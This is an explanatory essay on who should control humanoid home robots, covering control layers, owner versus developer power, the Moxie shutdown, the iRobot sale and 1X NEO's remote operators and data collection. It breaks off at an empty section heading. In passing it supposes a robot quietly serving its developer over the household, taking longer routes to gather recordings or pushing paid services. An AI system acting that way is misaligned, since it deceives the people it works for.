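# Who should control humanoid robots: owners, developers or governments, and what control would require

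## What it means to control a humanoid robot

The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, considers a robot humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in an environment designed for humans. It does not need legs. Humanoids carry cameras, microphones and strong arms, and many depend on software that a company can change or operate remotely, so the buyer is not the only one who can decide what the robot does.

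Six parties could affect what a humanoid robot does in a kitchen. Its owner, the person or organisation that has bought or leased it and keeps it, may have scheduled it to load the dishwasher while they are at work. A resident, meaning anyone who lives or works around the robot without owning it, might then tell it in person to leave the dishes alone. The developer, the company that sells the robot and runs its software, can update that software overnight. The AI model that turns speech and pictures into movement may come from another firm, the model supplier, which can alter the model or stop providing it. A regulator that learns of a fault in the arm can order the developer to disable every robot of that type. An intruder who has guessed the password to the owner's phone app can walk the robot to the front door. A visitor watching the robot move could not tell whose instruction it was carrying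 out.

### Where a command can enter

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a study of the G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree, describes robots as "networks of networks". Sensors capture data, computers process it, motors act on the result, and the sensors measure what happened. Examining this loop layer by layer helps because each layer can be accessed in a different way.

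The motors and the balance program form the lowest layer of control. The G1 has 43 degrees of freedom, meaning 43 independent ways its joints can move, and the balance program must constantly correct them to keep the robot from falling over. Anyone in the room can physically intervene at this layer by pushing the robot, pulling its battery or pressing a stop button, if the maker fitted one. Cutting the power can be dangerous, because a robot that goes limp while carrying a pan of boiling water will drop the pan and fall. Engineers therefore aim for a safe stop, which brings the robot to a harmless state before or without removing its power.

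The onboard computer reads the cameras and sends orders to the motors in the joints. It receives commands by cable or radio, and anyone who can install a program on it can control all the motors. These programs already come from several sources. Unitree's G1 combines the company's hardware and proprietary control software with open-source code that carries messages between the robot's parts, so the owner relies on programmers with whom they have no contract.

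The AI model may run on that same computer. According to 1X (2026), the American company that makes the home robot NEO, the robot's onboard processor handles perception, reasoning and decisions while relying little on the cloud. A developer can also run the model in a data centre. This matters for control because an onboard model stays the same until someone updates it and keeps working when the connection fails, whereas the supplier of a cloud model can change it between one request and the next or switch it off immediately. In both cases the robot receives commands as words and pictures, so anyone within earshot could give it one, as could a voice on the television.

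Owners usually control a humanoid robot through a phone app. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how NEO's owner can set a schedule by voice or in the app, mark places the robot must not enter, and steer it through a virtual-reality headset from anywhere in the world. But the app identifies the account rather than the person using it, so a former partner who still has the password can control the robot just as the owner can.

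The last layer is the developer's servers. They receive telemetry, which is data the robot sends back about its state and surroundings. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 sends this data without asking the user. The servers can also carry live commands, and they send remote updates, which are new software delivered over a network. A well-designed robot accepts an update only if it has been signed with a signing key, a secret number used to prove that the update comes from an authorised source. Robots that depend on the same developer's servers or signing keys form a fleet, and a command that enters at this layer can reach all of them.

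The regulator has no layer of its own, so it must order the developer or the owner to use an existing access point, unless the law requires makers to build another. The intruder also has to use someone else's access point or find one left open by accident.

### Six powers

"Control" in ordinary speech bundles together at least six powers, and different people can hold each of them.

| Power | In the kitchen | Who might hold it |
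|---|---|---|
| To stop the robot | Halting it safely as it reaches across a child towards the hob | Anyone near a stop button; the owner through the app; the developer through its servers |
| To give it tasks | Telling it to load the dishwasher, or to keep out of the bedroom | The owner; any resident whose voice it accepts |
| To operate it remotely | Moving its arms from elsewhere while seeing through its cameras (teleoperation) | The owner with a headset; the developer's staff |
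| To change its software | Sending an update that alters how hard it grips, or whose orders it accepts | Whoever holds the signing key |
| To see its data | Viewing its pictures, sound and map of the rooms | The developer; the model supplier, if the data passes through its servers; the owner, as far as the app allows |
| To withdraw the services it depends on | Closing the account, ending updates, switching off a cloud model | The developer; the model supplier |

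In many designs, whoever can change the robot's software can take away the other five powers, because an update can change what the stop command does or delete a no-go area without notice. Withdrawing services is different from stopping the robot. A robot that loses its cloud model while cooking may still stand, balance and hold a knife, but no longer understand the word "stop".

Owning a robot, possessing it and controlling it are therefore separate. 1X sells NEO for $20,000 or rents it for $499 a month, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. The buyer owns the robot and the subscriber presumably does not, but both have it at home, and neither arrangement determines who can change its software. A cleaner who is alone with the robot for an afternoon possesses it without owning it. The developer may neither own nor possess the robot and still hold four or five of the six powers.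 *Responsible Humanoids* (Lemaignan, Moon and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a humanoid used for care or companionship may appear to care for somebody while distant manufacturers or service providers control its real objectives and data flows.

Complete human control would mean that an identifiable person or body holds each of the six powers, and that each power works whatever the robot's own software does. The second condition is harder to meet. A button wired to a separate safety circuit could meet it for stopping the robot, but a spoken "stop" does not if the AI model has to recognize the command and act on it. The condition is even harder to meet for giving tasks, because no circuit can interpret "load the dishwasher". The nearest equivalent is for people to be able to replace software that does not follow instructions.

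Under this definition, control can be complete whether one party holds all the powers or several share them, and whether or not those parties are good. Six different bodies could share the powers, or one ministry could hold them all, over every robot in the country, without the residents' knowledge. Control is incomplete if a robot can refuse an order to pin somebody to the floor and nobody can override it, even if the refusal is good for that person.

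### What makes a home robot intrusive

A humanoid robot is more intrusive than the devices already in homes because it senses continuously, moves by itself, and can act on people and things in private rooms. A smart speaker hears a quarrel in the kitchen but cannot follow anyone upstairs, and a robot vacuum cleaner can move around the floor but cannot open a drawer.

NEO combines sensors, physical strength and network connections. According to SlashGear, it has four microphones and a set of fish-eye cameras, and it remembers the home well enough to tell the owner where the keys are. The robot weighs about 30 kilograms, can carry 25 and can lift as much as 70, although the tendons that drive its limbs limit the force it can exert by accident. It connects by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. A robot with a working mobile connection can still be reached remotely after a worried resident unplugs the router.

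Protective settings help, but they leave gaps and can limit what the robot does. 1X promises to blur people in the picture that a remote helper sees, but SMARTmania points out that the helper can still see the rest of the household, including letters on the table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom will not clean it. Regulators have begun to treat private rooms as a special case. A mandatory ethics standard that China's industry ministry proposed in December 2026 would require automatic safeguards in private settings and define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators, regulators and recyclers (Global Times, 2026). It mentions residents mainly as people whose consent the others must obtain.

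### How many there are, and what they can do alone

China made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, roughly 90% of estimated world production, according to British press reports relayed by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. That fits the consultancy Omdia's estimate of some 13,000 shipped worldwide, cited in People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). The IFR's total for the same year is only about 7,000, but it leaves out consumer and military robots.

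The numbers for 2026 are much larger and much less certain. Global Times reports that an official of the Chinese ministry said in October that China had produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and would pass 100,000 by the end of it. Market trackers counted far fewer shipments worldwide in those six months. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 by the research firm IDC. Unsold stock might explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain all of it, because an industry committee gave the figure of 40,000 as shipments, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The organisations probably differ over what counts as a humanoid,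 and the official figure is safest treated as an upper estimate. Even the lowest count is nearly four times that for the first half of 2025.

Probably very few of these machines work in ordinary homes, and the rules for those that do are still undecided. According to IDC, about 69% of the shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres. TechNode puts more than 70% in "industrial and commercial applications", which could include much stage work. Neither breakdown gives a figure for private homes. 1X said in April 2026 that NEO robots from its new Californian factory were going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, with the first customer deliveries planned for later in the year. It also said that it had taken orders for its first year's capacity, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. Customers outside the United States will wait until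 2027 at the earliest, according to SMARTmania.

Current robots also need a lot of help. SlashGear reports that when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025, a person in a headset controlled the robot for every task. SMARTmania describes an early press trial, probably the same one, in which the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The first owners will get a machine that can do basic chores alone, though cooking will be blocked at first. They can book a 1X employee to steer it through tasks it hasn't yet learned.

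Industrial robots have got further, though much of the evidence comes from the firms that sell them. UBTECH, a Shenzhen maker, put the average output of humanoids at 30 to 40% of a human worker's and expected about 80% by early 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots step from spectacle toward scalable industrial reality* (2025). At a Beijing trade show in August 2026, a firefighting humanoid shut a gas valve and aimed an extinguisher without a remote control. That same month another robot ran at 12.66 metres a second, faster than Usain Bolt, and then hit a wall, according to Vesti.bg's *Китайски робот надмина рекорда на Юсейн Болт* (2026), which relays The Economist. Both scenes fit the view of Lemaignan and colleagues that walking and running have improved enormously while handling objects, which is most of the work in a kitchen, remains far behind.

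Humanoid robots cannot yet finish household chores alone, and this affects who has power over them now. While they need help, remote operation is part of the daily service, which gives people outside the home a routine reason to look inside. Developers also want recordings of real robots doing real tasks, because these are the scarcest and most valuable data for training better models. If the models improve, control will depend less on remote operation and more on the power to change the software.

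### Four views and two questions of fact

People disagree about who should hold the six powers. Some would give them to the owner, who paid for the robot and lives with it. Others prefer the developer, who knows the machine best and can repair a fault in every house at once. A third group would reserve the decisive powers for public authorities, since residents and neighbours never signed the developer's contract and the owner cannot consent on their behalf. Others think nobody should have complete control, because any robot strong enough to be useful could also hurt people on command, so it should sometimes refuse orders.

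People disagree about who should control humanoid robots partly because they hold different values, which no measurement will settle, and partly because they hold different beliefs about two factual questions. The first is whether a developer's remote access makes robots safer on balance, since intruders could also get in through the channel used for repairs. The second is what happens when a single party, such as a company, a government or a thief with a stolen signing key, can command a whole fleet.

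## The case for control by the owner

Most people would expect whoever buys a humanoid robot to control it, as they would with a car or a drill. *Designed In*, an essay in the newsletter The Body Problem, argues that control should belong to the owner rather than the manufacturer, the AI provider or the government. It demands that owners be able to verify what software their robot is running, confirm that nobody has altered it remotely without their consent, and use the robot without a network.

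These demands are narrower than the slogan. The developer can still write the software, as most owners would want, but it can no longer change the robot against the owner's wishes or disable it by closing a server. Of the six powers, the owner gains a veto over software changes, and the power to withdraw services becomes much weaker because the robot can keep working without them.

### Property, privacy and loyalty

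The owner of a washing machine can run it at midnight, take the back off, and keep using it after the manufacturer has closed. The buyer of a NEO humanoid robot has less control if the developer keeps the signing key, because the developer can then change the robot after the sale. *Designed In* therefore calls for "a property right applied to the informational layer of a physical device", meaning that owning a robot should include a say over the software that moves it.

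A developer can reply that the buyer agreed to updates in the contract. The essay responds with an invented example in which a logistics company runs 300 robots in a dozen warehouses and a reputable manufacturer sends them a retrained AI model. The update raises the robots' success rate at grasping objects by 4% in laboratory tests, but it also makes them move 12% more slowly in certain aisles, which the company has no means of detecting. The essay argues that a duty to disclose would have been enough when Apple slowed down older iPhones in 2017 without telling customers. But a manufacturer that retrains a model doesn't know everything it has changed and so can't disclose it all, which means the customer has agreed to changes that neither side can fully describe.

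This is a good argument for letting owners refuse an update and keep the version they know, but a weaker one for the demand to verify the software. An owner can confirm that the robot is running the same files as yesterday, but not what those files will make it do in a kitchen the developer never tested. *Designed In* concedes that operators have no practical way to check a learned model, and that robots improve through updates across a fleet. An owner who freezes the software to avoid bad changes therefore also misses these improvements.

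The property argument also does little for people who rent their robot. The privacy argument covers both renters and buyers, because people need privacy at home whether or not they own the robot. If information never leaves the robot, no developer can lose it, sell it or hand it to a government. *Designed In* gives the example of Matic, a Californian company whose home robots have five cameras and do all their perception and navigation on board, so their maps stay in the house.

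Moxie, a small talking robot for children from the American company Embodied, depended much more on outside companies. It used AI from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The Mozilla Foundation's privacy review *Moxie Robot* highlighted a passage in Embodied's privacy policy that asked parents to teach their child never to provide personal information without permission. Few small children could follow that rule with a robot sold for them to confide in. Embodied said it processed much of the information on the robot and stored no raw audio or video, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, but parents had no way to check this.

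The argument from loyalty is that a robot in your house should serve you and not its seller, which keeping your secrets doesn't guarantee. Developers earn money from subscriptions and want training data, so a robot might take a longer route through the house because it yields better recordings, or recommend the developer's paid service when a cheaper repair would do. A family would find this much harder to catch than a human cleaner taking commission from a shop, because it can see what the robot does but not the objective behind it.

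Supporters of owner control conclude that owners can put little trust in a company's promise of loyalty if the company can rewrite the robot's software. Even if its managers are sincere, the company may run out of money or be taken over. Both have already happened to makers of home robots.

### When the company closes

Embodied launched Moxie, a robot that originally cost $799, in 2020 to help children practise conversation and social skills. Some parents of autistic children came to rely on it. In early December 2024, the company announced that it was shutting down. AppleInsider's *The death of a robot designed for autistic children* attributes the shutdown to the cost of running a language model in the cloud and argues for AI that runs on the device. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* gives a more immediate cause, the last-minute withdrawal of its lead investor, and says Moxie would probably stop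 working within days.

Customers had few rights. Moxie could not function without the company's servers, and the parents' app would close too. Embodied offered no refunds, though it said that if it found a buyer, it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Customers paying in instalments had to contact their lender. Embodied described its warning as a courtesy because the terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice.

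Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reproduces a conversation in which an owner tells her Moxie that she loves it, and the robot asks whether she would like to share a memory before they say goodbye. Longreads (2026), excerpting Sara Harrison's report for MIT Technology Review, quotes a parent who hoped that Embodied would give the family a couple of days to say goodbye. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, analysed the company's public messages and users' reactions online, and found that Embodied had planned no proper ending, which left parents to handle the technical problems and the grief. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don’t Want You to Die*, propose that several parties should share responsibility for protecting children in this position. Losing a humanoid that helped somebody out of bed each morning would be more dangerous.

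Embodied had also told customers that nobody could replicate its cloud services locally. Within weeks its chief technology officer, Justin Beghtol, had built a program that came close to replacing them. Embodied's notice to customers, *OpenMoxie Release*, explained that owners could run the program at home instead of using the company's servers, but first had to install a final official update. The servers would close by 30 January 2025 at the latest, and any robot without both the update and the program would then stop working.

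OpenMoxie is the best evidence in this case for owner control, because it showed that the robot's dependence on Embodied was partly a design choice. But owners needed Embodied to end that dependence, through the same update system that had maintained it, and the company could have closed without doing so.

Another company then bought the rights to Moxie and relaunched it in 2025. Embodied had warned that any buyer would receive users' data and decide how to use it, but the new company told families that it had not received their data and that Moxie would not remember their children. Inc. Russia reports that this company later announced it was also closing, and advised customers to delete their data and move to OpenMoxie, the version that owners run themselves, which has so far outlasted both companies.

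Other home robot companies have failed, as Moxie's maker did. Anki closed abruptly less than a year after the makers of two other home robots, Jibo and Kuri, had given up. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* described the three as among the most viable companies in the market. Humanoid makers may fail too. Katja Forbes (2026), in *We Do the Body. The Customer Does the Brain*, notes that China's economic planning agency expects the industry to consolidate, and predicts that companies without revenue will dissolve or sell themselves.

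### When the company changes hands

iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025. It had sold more than 50 million devices, according to Demaitre (2026), in *iRobot emerges from Chapter 11 as restructured Picea U.S. subsidiary*. Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, put its share of the American robot vacuum market at 42%. The buyer was Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that already manufactured most of iRobot's products. A month earlier, Picea had bought $190.7 million of iRobot's debt from the investment firm Carlyle, as Yicai Global's *China’s Picea Robotics to Acquire iRobot* reports. The plan wiped out the existing shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025), and Picea completed the takeover on 23 January 2026.

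iRobot assured customers that the restructuring would not affect their vacuum cleaners. The harder question was what would happen to the maps. According to *Designed In*, Roombas have stored maps of their owners' homes in the cloud since 2018, including the position of the furniture and cleaning patterns that show when people are out. Demaitre recalls that when privacy advocates objected to the company's mapping plans, Colin Angle, then its chief executive, said that iRobot "does not – and will not – sell customers' personal information". iRobot could keep that promise to the letter and the maps could still end up under new ownership, because Picea bought the company and had no need to buy the data separately.

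iRobot (2026) announced a safeguard along with the takeover. A new American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, is responsible for protecting American customers' data. It has its own chief executive, a data security officer based in the United States and an independent board of US citizens, and iRobot says that the arrangement keeps customer data separate from its foreign owner. *Designed In* claims that the data "now flows to a Chinese company". It doesn't mention iRobot Safe, though, and it offers no evidence that any map has reached Picea. Its concern rests on who owns the company and on a Chinese law that requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence. The safeguard may well work.

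Customers had no part in choosing the arrangement. iRobot lists them among the people the arrangement should reassure, but describes no way for them to approve it or object. The sale of the company would not have put the maps at risk if they had stayed on the vacuum cleaners.

### Owners who supply their own model

Security is another reason for owner control, even when the developer is solvent and well run. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in his doctoral thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, complains that vendors take too little responsibility for their robots' security and shift the burden to users. Users who carry that burden would seem to need a right to repair, including access to the software and permission to install fixes that the manufacturer hasn't provided. Without these, an owner who learns of a flaw can only wait for the vendor or switch the robot off. Repair and data-access laws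 could provide some of this access.

The Tuesday Labs, a team in Delhi, has done much more than repair its robot. According to Forbes, the team bought a Unitree G1, named it Maya, dressed it in clothes from a local market and gave it Gemma 4, an AI model from Google. It runs locally, so nobody at Unitree's headquarters in Hangzhou can switch the model off. Maya now walks around Delhi talking to people and gesturing as it speaks.

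Unitree encourages owners to run their own AI models on its robots. "We do the body and the balance," its marketing vice-president told Forbes. "Our customer does the brain." Its G1 starts at about $16,000 and comes with programming tools and a slot for an additional Nvidia computer. By contrast, the American company Figure develops both the body and the AI model, as does Boston Dynamics for its four-legged robot, Spot. So for now, whether owners can run their own model depends on how the manufacturer has chosen to make money.

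Maya shows that owners can replace the AI model on a humanoid, at least one used to walk around and talk. Forbes does not describe it doing housework. Its owners do not control the whole machine, because Unitree still supplies the software that keeps it upright. A new AI model also would not by itself stop the telemetry that researchers found the G1 sending. The speech company ElevenLabs provides Maya's voice and could presumably silence the robot if the voice runs on its servers. The Delhi team decides what Maya does and can keep its model running without Unitree, but other parties may still hold some of the power to change the underlying software and see the robot's data.

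Forbes suspects that Unitree does not know Maya exists. The company acknowledged in a stock-exchange filing that it does not fully understand how customers use its robots. A supporter of owner control might welcome this because it protects owners' privacy, but people who meet Maya in the street have more reason to want someone besides the owner to know how the robot is used.

### When the owner is the danger

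The owners discussed so far are worried parents and a creative team with a robot in a market outfit, but full control would give the same powers to an owner who wanted to hurt somebody. A robot strong enough to carry the shopping can also hold a door shut. Even if the developer has trained the model to refuse an order to hurt somebody, an owner who can replace the model can remove that refusal. Full owner control therefore conflicts with having robots that refuse orders.

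Neglect will probably be more common than malice. Embodied released OpenMoxie without promising maintenance or security patches, and told owners that they took full responsibility for running it. This arrangement may be tolerable for a small talking robot, but a humanoid with an unrepaired fault in its grip endangers everyone in the room. Security flaws can also affect people outside the home. *Designed In* describes a vulnerability in several Unitree robots, including the G1, that would let a compromised robot infect others within Bluetooth range, so one owner's failure to update could put a neighbour's robot at risk.

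An owner can use the robot to spy on somebody without exploiting a fault or replacing its model. A man with a NEO can put on his headset at work and look around the flat where his partner is. A robot that stores where the keys are may also store who came to the door. Parents could watch a teenager this way, and a family could watch a grandmother's carer. An employer could watch a cleaner by sending the robot to tidy whichever room the cleaner is in.

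Protections against the developer do not help these people. If a robot stores every recording on board under a key that only the owner holds, the company cannot see the recordings but the owner can see all of them. This could even leave an abused partner worse off. A court might be able to make a developer produce its records of remote sessions, but if the robot is offline, the only records may be held by the abuser, who has the most reason to delete them.

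*Designed In* states its principle by giving "sovereign authority" to "the person in whose space a robot exerts force" and identifying that person as the owner. This overlooks cases where the two differ. In a care home, the owner is an organisation and the space is somebody's bedroom. In a shared flat, one tenant may own the robot while four people live with it.

In such places the three arguments for owner control no longer all favour the same person. The property argument favours whoever paid for the robot. The privacy argument covers everyone who lives in the home, who may sometimes need protection from the owner. The loyalty argument favours the person the robot is there to serve, so if a son buys a robot to help his mother, it ought to be loyal to her.

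### Rights for people who did not buy the robot

Supporters of owner control can accept all this and keep their view, because ownership has always had limits. A car's owner may not drive it at pedestrians, and in most places a landlord may not walk in on a tenant at will. A robot's owner could likewise direct it within limits, while residents held rights that the owner could not cancel. The six powers might then be divided as follows.

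| Power | What the owner would decide | What residents would keep |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the robot | When it works and when it stays off | Anyone present can stop it safely, and nobody can restart it from elsewhere without their agreement |
| To give it tasks | Chores, schedules and areas it must not enter | Each adult can keep it out of their own room; nobody can order it to restrain or follow them |
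| To operate it remotely | Whether to use a headset or admit the developer's staff | A warning light or sound that the owner cannot disable |
| To change its software | Whether to accept an update or install another model | Urgent safety repairs go ahead, and no replacement removes the residents' rights |
| To see its data | Access to task records and maps of shared rooms | Other adults' recordings stay closed without their agreement, and they can see who has looked |
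| To withdraw the services it depends on | Whether to leave the developer or run the robot offline | Advance notice for anyone who relies on it for care |

Some of these rights would be fairly easy to secure. If the circuit that powers the cameras also powers a warning light, no change to the software can turn off the light while the cameras are running. Other rights are harder to secure. To keep a resident's recordings closed to the owner, the robot has to recognise the resident, which means storing a description of their face or voice. Children's rights are also hard to define. Most people would let a parent check on a toddler through the robot, but fewer would accept the same for a sixteen-year-old, and an app setting can't determine the age at which parents should lose that access.

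Consent will also fail to protect some of the people who most need protection. A carer who may lose her job if she objects to the cameras isn't free to object, and somebody who is afraid of their partner may agree to anything. The protections that matter most to them should therefore work without anybody having to ask for them. The warning light should come on for every remote session, even those the resident has supposedly agreed to.

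The greatest difficulty is enforcement. An owner with unrestricted power over the software could quickly delete most of the protections listed in the right-hand column. Engineers can put some protections into hardware and let owners control most of the software, but owners must not be able to change the part that protects residents. Someone else must then maintain that part, most obviously the developer that wrote it.

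## The case for control by the developer

Supporters of developer control want the company to maintain the software that protects residents, decide what the robot may do at all, install updates without asking, and stop any robot it believes to be dangerous. The owner would choose the chores and the hours within those limits. Most buyers are used to some version of this arrangement from their phones and cars. 1X is bringing much of it into the home with NEO.

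### Faults that no single owner would notice

Suppose a robot's hand fails to close properly once in every 10,000 hours of work. An owner whose robot works four hours a day, about as long as NEO's battery lasts, would see this happen once in nearly seven years and would probably blame something else, such as a wet plate. A developer with 10,000 robots working the same hours would receive about four reports a day. It could find the pattern, write a correction and send it overnight to every robot, including those that had not yet had the problem.

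Carmakers already fix some safety faults with remote software updates. In a traditional recall, the manufacturer writes to owners and waits for them to take the car to a garage, which some never do. A remote update doesn't depend on the owner to act. This matters more for a robot than for a phone, because a faulty robot may drop a plate on a guest, who could not have installed the update. Software can't mend a robot's frayed tendon, but it can stop the robot from lifting things until a technician comes.

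The developer also knows things about the robot's body that an owner can't see. 1X makes NEO's motors, batteries and sensors itself. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X rates the tendon drive that moves the limbs for two million cycles at its normal load but only 100,000 at three times that load. An owner who installed a different AI model might not notice that it pulled much harder, and could wear out the drive up to twenty times as fast. The page also gives an upper limit for the head injury that NEO could cause, on a scale used in crash tests. That limit presumably assumes that 1X's own software is moving the arms.

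1X uses what it knows about NEO to keep the robot away from some jobs. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that 1X has blocked cooking for the first owners, and that its founder and chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says the robot can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. A household might accept the risk of a robot using a chef's knife, but its guests would share that risk without having agreed to it. The developer is better placed than any of them to know how often the robot's hand slips.

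When a robot injures a visitor, the visitor's lawyer and the newspapers will probably look first to the company that built it. Supporters of developer control conclude that a company which answers for a robot's behaviour must be able to control it, since it would otherwise pay for risks that other people create. How far the law makes developers pay is a separate question, but the argument works only for a company that accepts liability. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) cap the company's total liability at the $200 deposit, even for negligence, as far as the law allows. That cap applies to the reservation, and the contract for the robot itself may set a different one. A developer that kept control of its robots but capped its liability for injuries in the same way would give up one of its best reasons for having control.

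### What NEO does alone

In *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch announcement, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise that from the first day NEO will open the door for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. They also describe it folding laundry and tidying shelves on a schedule. 1X's AI model, Redwood, controls the robot's walking and its hands together. The robot is supposed to gain abilities with every software update, so somebody who pays $20,000 is partly paying for software that 1X hasn't written yet. An owner who refused all updates would have only the abilities the robot came with.

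NEO's product page describes the robot as autonomous by default, but Børnich admitted that human operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. He has also said that NEO will handle most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well to begin with, SlashGear reports.

In January 2026 the company presented a second model, the 1X World Model, intended for chores that nobody has shown the robot. It generates a short video of the chore being done, then converts the video into movements. In demonstrations NEO ironed a shirt and scrubbed a plate this way. SMARTmania notes that the model needed twelve seconds of computing for every five seconds of movement and still had difficulty with pouring.

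1X had apparently delivered no NEO robots to paying customers by late September 2026. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, written after 24 September, reported that 1X was still accepting pre-orders and treated its delivery dates as plans rather than evidence that households were using the robot. Most claims about living with NEO therefore rest on 1X's promises.

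### A session in Expert Mode

1X employees in the United States, called Experts, steer NEO through unfamiliar chores. SMARTmania gives the example of getting the house ready for dinner guests, which involves many steps in the right order. The owner chooses the time, and the Expert can't connect until the owner lets them in, by voice or on the phone. Rings of light where the robot's ears would be then change colour (to blue, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*). The owner can end the task through the app at any time.

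The expert sees the home through the two cameras in NEO's head, at about adult eye level. The blurring that 1X promises can hide only people the software recognises, so someone partly hidden by a door, or a face in a framed photograph, may stay visible. No-go areas limit where the robot walks, but a wide-angle camera in the hallway may still see into the bedroom through an open door.

These are sensible protections against a misunderstanding or a nosy employee, but they offer less against a dishonest company or an intruder in its systems, because they appear to depend on software that 1X can change. For example, the product page says the ear rings also show the state of the battery and whether NEO is paying attention, so a program presumably sets their colour. An altered program could leave them unchanged while somebody was watching. A visitor would also have to know what blue means. NEO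 needs its cameras to walk, so they keep working when the rings are another colour.

1X says that NEO will need less and less help from the company's experts. An article in The Robot Report, a trade publication, argued that 1X should instead build its business on remote work, with people steering robots in homes, hotels and care homes from miles away, though it conceded that this would raise privacy concerns. Ynet News' *NEO* raises the concern that the operators may be poorly paid for work that trains the machines meant to replace them. If remote work proved more profitable than autonomy, a developer would have little reason to make its robots independent of its staff.

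### Why the developer wants the recordings

Each session also produces training data, which pairs what the cameras saw, such as a sink full of dishes, with the movements a competent person made in response. Engineers usually train the AI model on this data through imitation learning, adjusting the model until it produces similar movements in response to similar images. They can then send the improved model to every robot, so a household in Ohio may benefit from a session in California.

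Factory robots already learn like this. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company distinct from the maker of Moxie, starts its humanoid on each new job under a human operator and records every run. The company says the robot typically takes over within a month, and other robots can then use what it learned. A factory owner can agree to recording fairly easily because nobody lives in the factory. Recordings from homes are harder to get but more useful, because every home has different things in different places and the people living there keep moving them.

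Børnich describes the exchange as a social contract. "If we don’t have your data, we can’t make the product better," he says in eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, adding that the product isn't for everyone. Dar Sleeper, his colleague at 1X, spoke just as plainly to Koetsier in *Neo humanoid robot* about the value of deploying robots and learning from them.

Owners can decline to share their data, at least on paper. In published answers to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X promises that anyone can opt out of helping to improve NEO and that the company neither sells the data nor builds a profile from it. SMARTmania adds that the robot should work without sharing. It will sometimes send sensor readings to 1X's servers to finish a task, but the company says it doesn't store them there. Yet The Jerusalem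 Post reports that 1X will ask early customers to agree that operators can look into their homes so that it can collect training data. Both accounts can be true if the opt-out covers what 1X may keep and learn from, while anyone who wants help with a difficult chore must still let an expert see the room. Under an opt-out, owners also share their data unless they object.

Developers have some evidence that the right training data matters, but it doesn't show that the data must come from customers' homes. In September 2026 Figure, an American rival of 1X, reported that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes where they had never trained, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A version trained in the same way, but without the company's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%. Figure ran the test itself, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the right data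 matters enormously. However, that dataset recorded human behaviour, and 1X's own World Model draws on a huge quantity of video from the internet. Developers can reply that such material doesn't show how hard a robot must grip a wet glass, or what happens when it gets this wrong. This is a good reason to collect some recordings from real homes, perhaps those of volunteers or employees, but a weaker reason to collect them from every customer who hasn't objected.

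Few people seem eager to let a robot learn from data in their home. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about the idea, and of the 870 who answered, 48 were happy with it, 340 thought it sounded awful and a total breach of privacy, and 409 were unsure but still liked the idea of a robot housekeeper. Followers of a technology site who choose to answer a poll are not a fair sample of the public, but they are probably keener on gadgets than most people.

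### What a buyer signs

The first contract between 1X and a NEO customer covers only a place in the queue. The customer pays a deposit and waits for an invitation to buy. 1X shows the Terms of Sale at the time of purchase, and the customer doesn't have to accept them until then. Customers can withdraw with a full refund until fourteen days after the invitation, so they can read the conditions before paying $20,000 for a robot. 1X can cancel the order at any time and for any reason.

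These early terms don't cover software updates or whether 1X may suspend a robot's services. AiNews' *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*, which was written with help from ChatGPT and may be unreliable, reports that buyers will get updates without paying for a subscription. Even if that is correct, it is unclear whether an owner can refuse an update. Rental customers are in a simpler position because they must extend the subscription or return the robot at the end of the term.

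1X's terms limit NEO to personal, domestic use and forbid the customer to resell or distribute "the Robot (or your Pre-Order)" to any third party. A ban on reselling pre-orders would be ordinary, but this one, read literally, also stops somebody who has paid in full from selling a used robot to a neighbour. That seems inconsistent with the "full ownership" that SlashGear says the price includes. The later Terms of Sale may drop the ban, and a court might not enforce it. A developer could defend it on safety grounds, since a company that doesn't know who has a robot can't warn them about a fault. But a duty to register the new owner would solve that problem without forbidding the sale. 1X also keeps the right to transfer its own side of the contract to anyone, while the customer needs its written permission to do the same.

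1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which customers accept when they pre-order, covers names, payments and the tracking of website visitors. It doesn't mention pictures or sound from a robot. It also states that 1X does not knowingly collect information from children, which is a reasonable promise for a website, but no company could keep it if its robot carried cameras around a family home. 1X will presumably publish fuller rules before NEO reaches many customers. Under the existing policy, the company can change the terms at any time and announce most changes by posting the new version with a new date. A customer who dislikes new rules for a robot can't stop using it as easily as a visitor can leave a website, because the customer has already paid for the robot and may need the next update to keep it safe.

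### Where the company and the owner want different things

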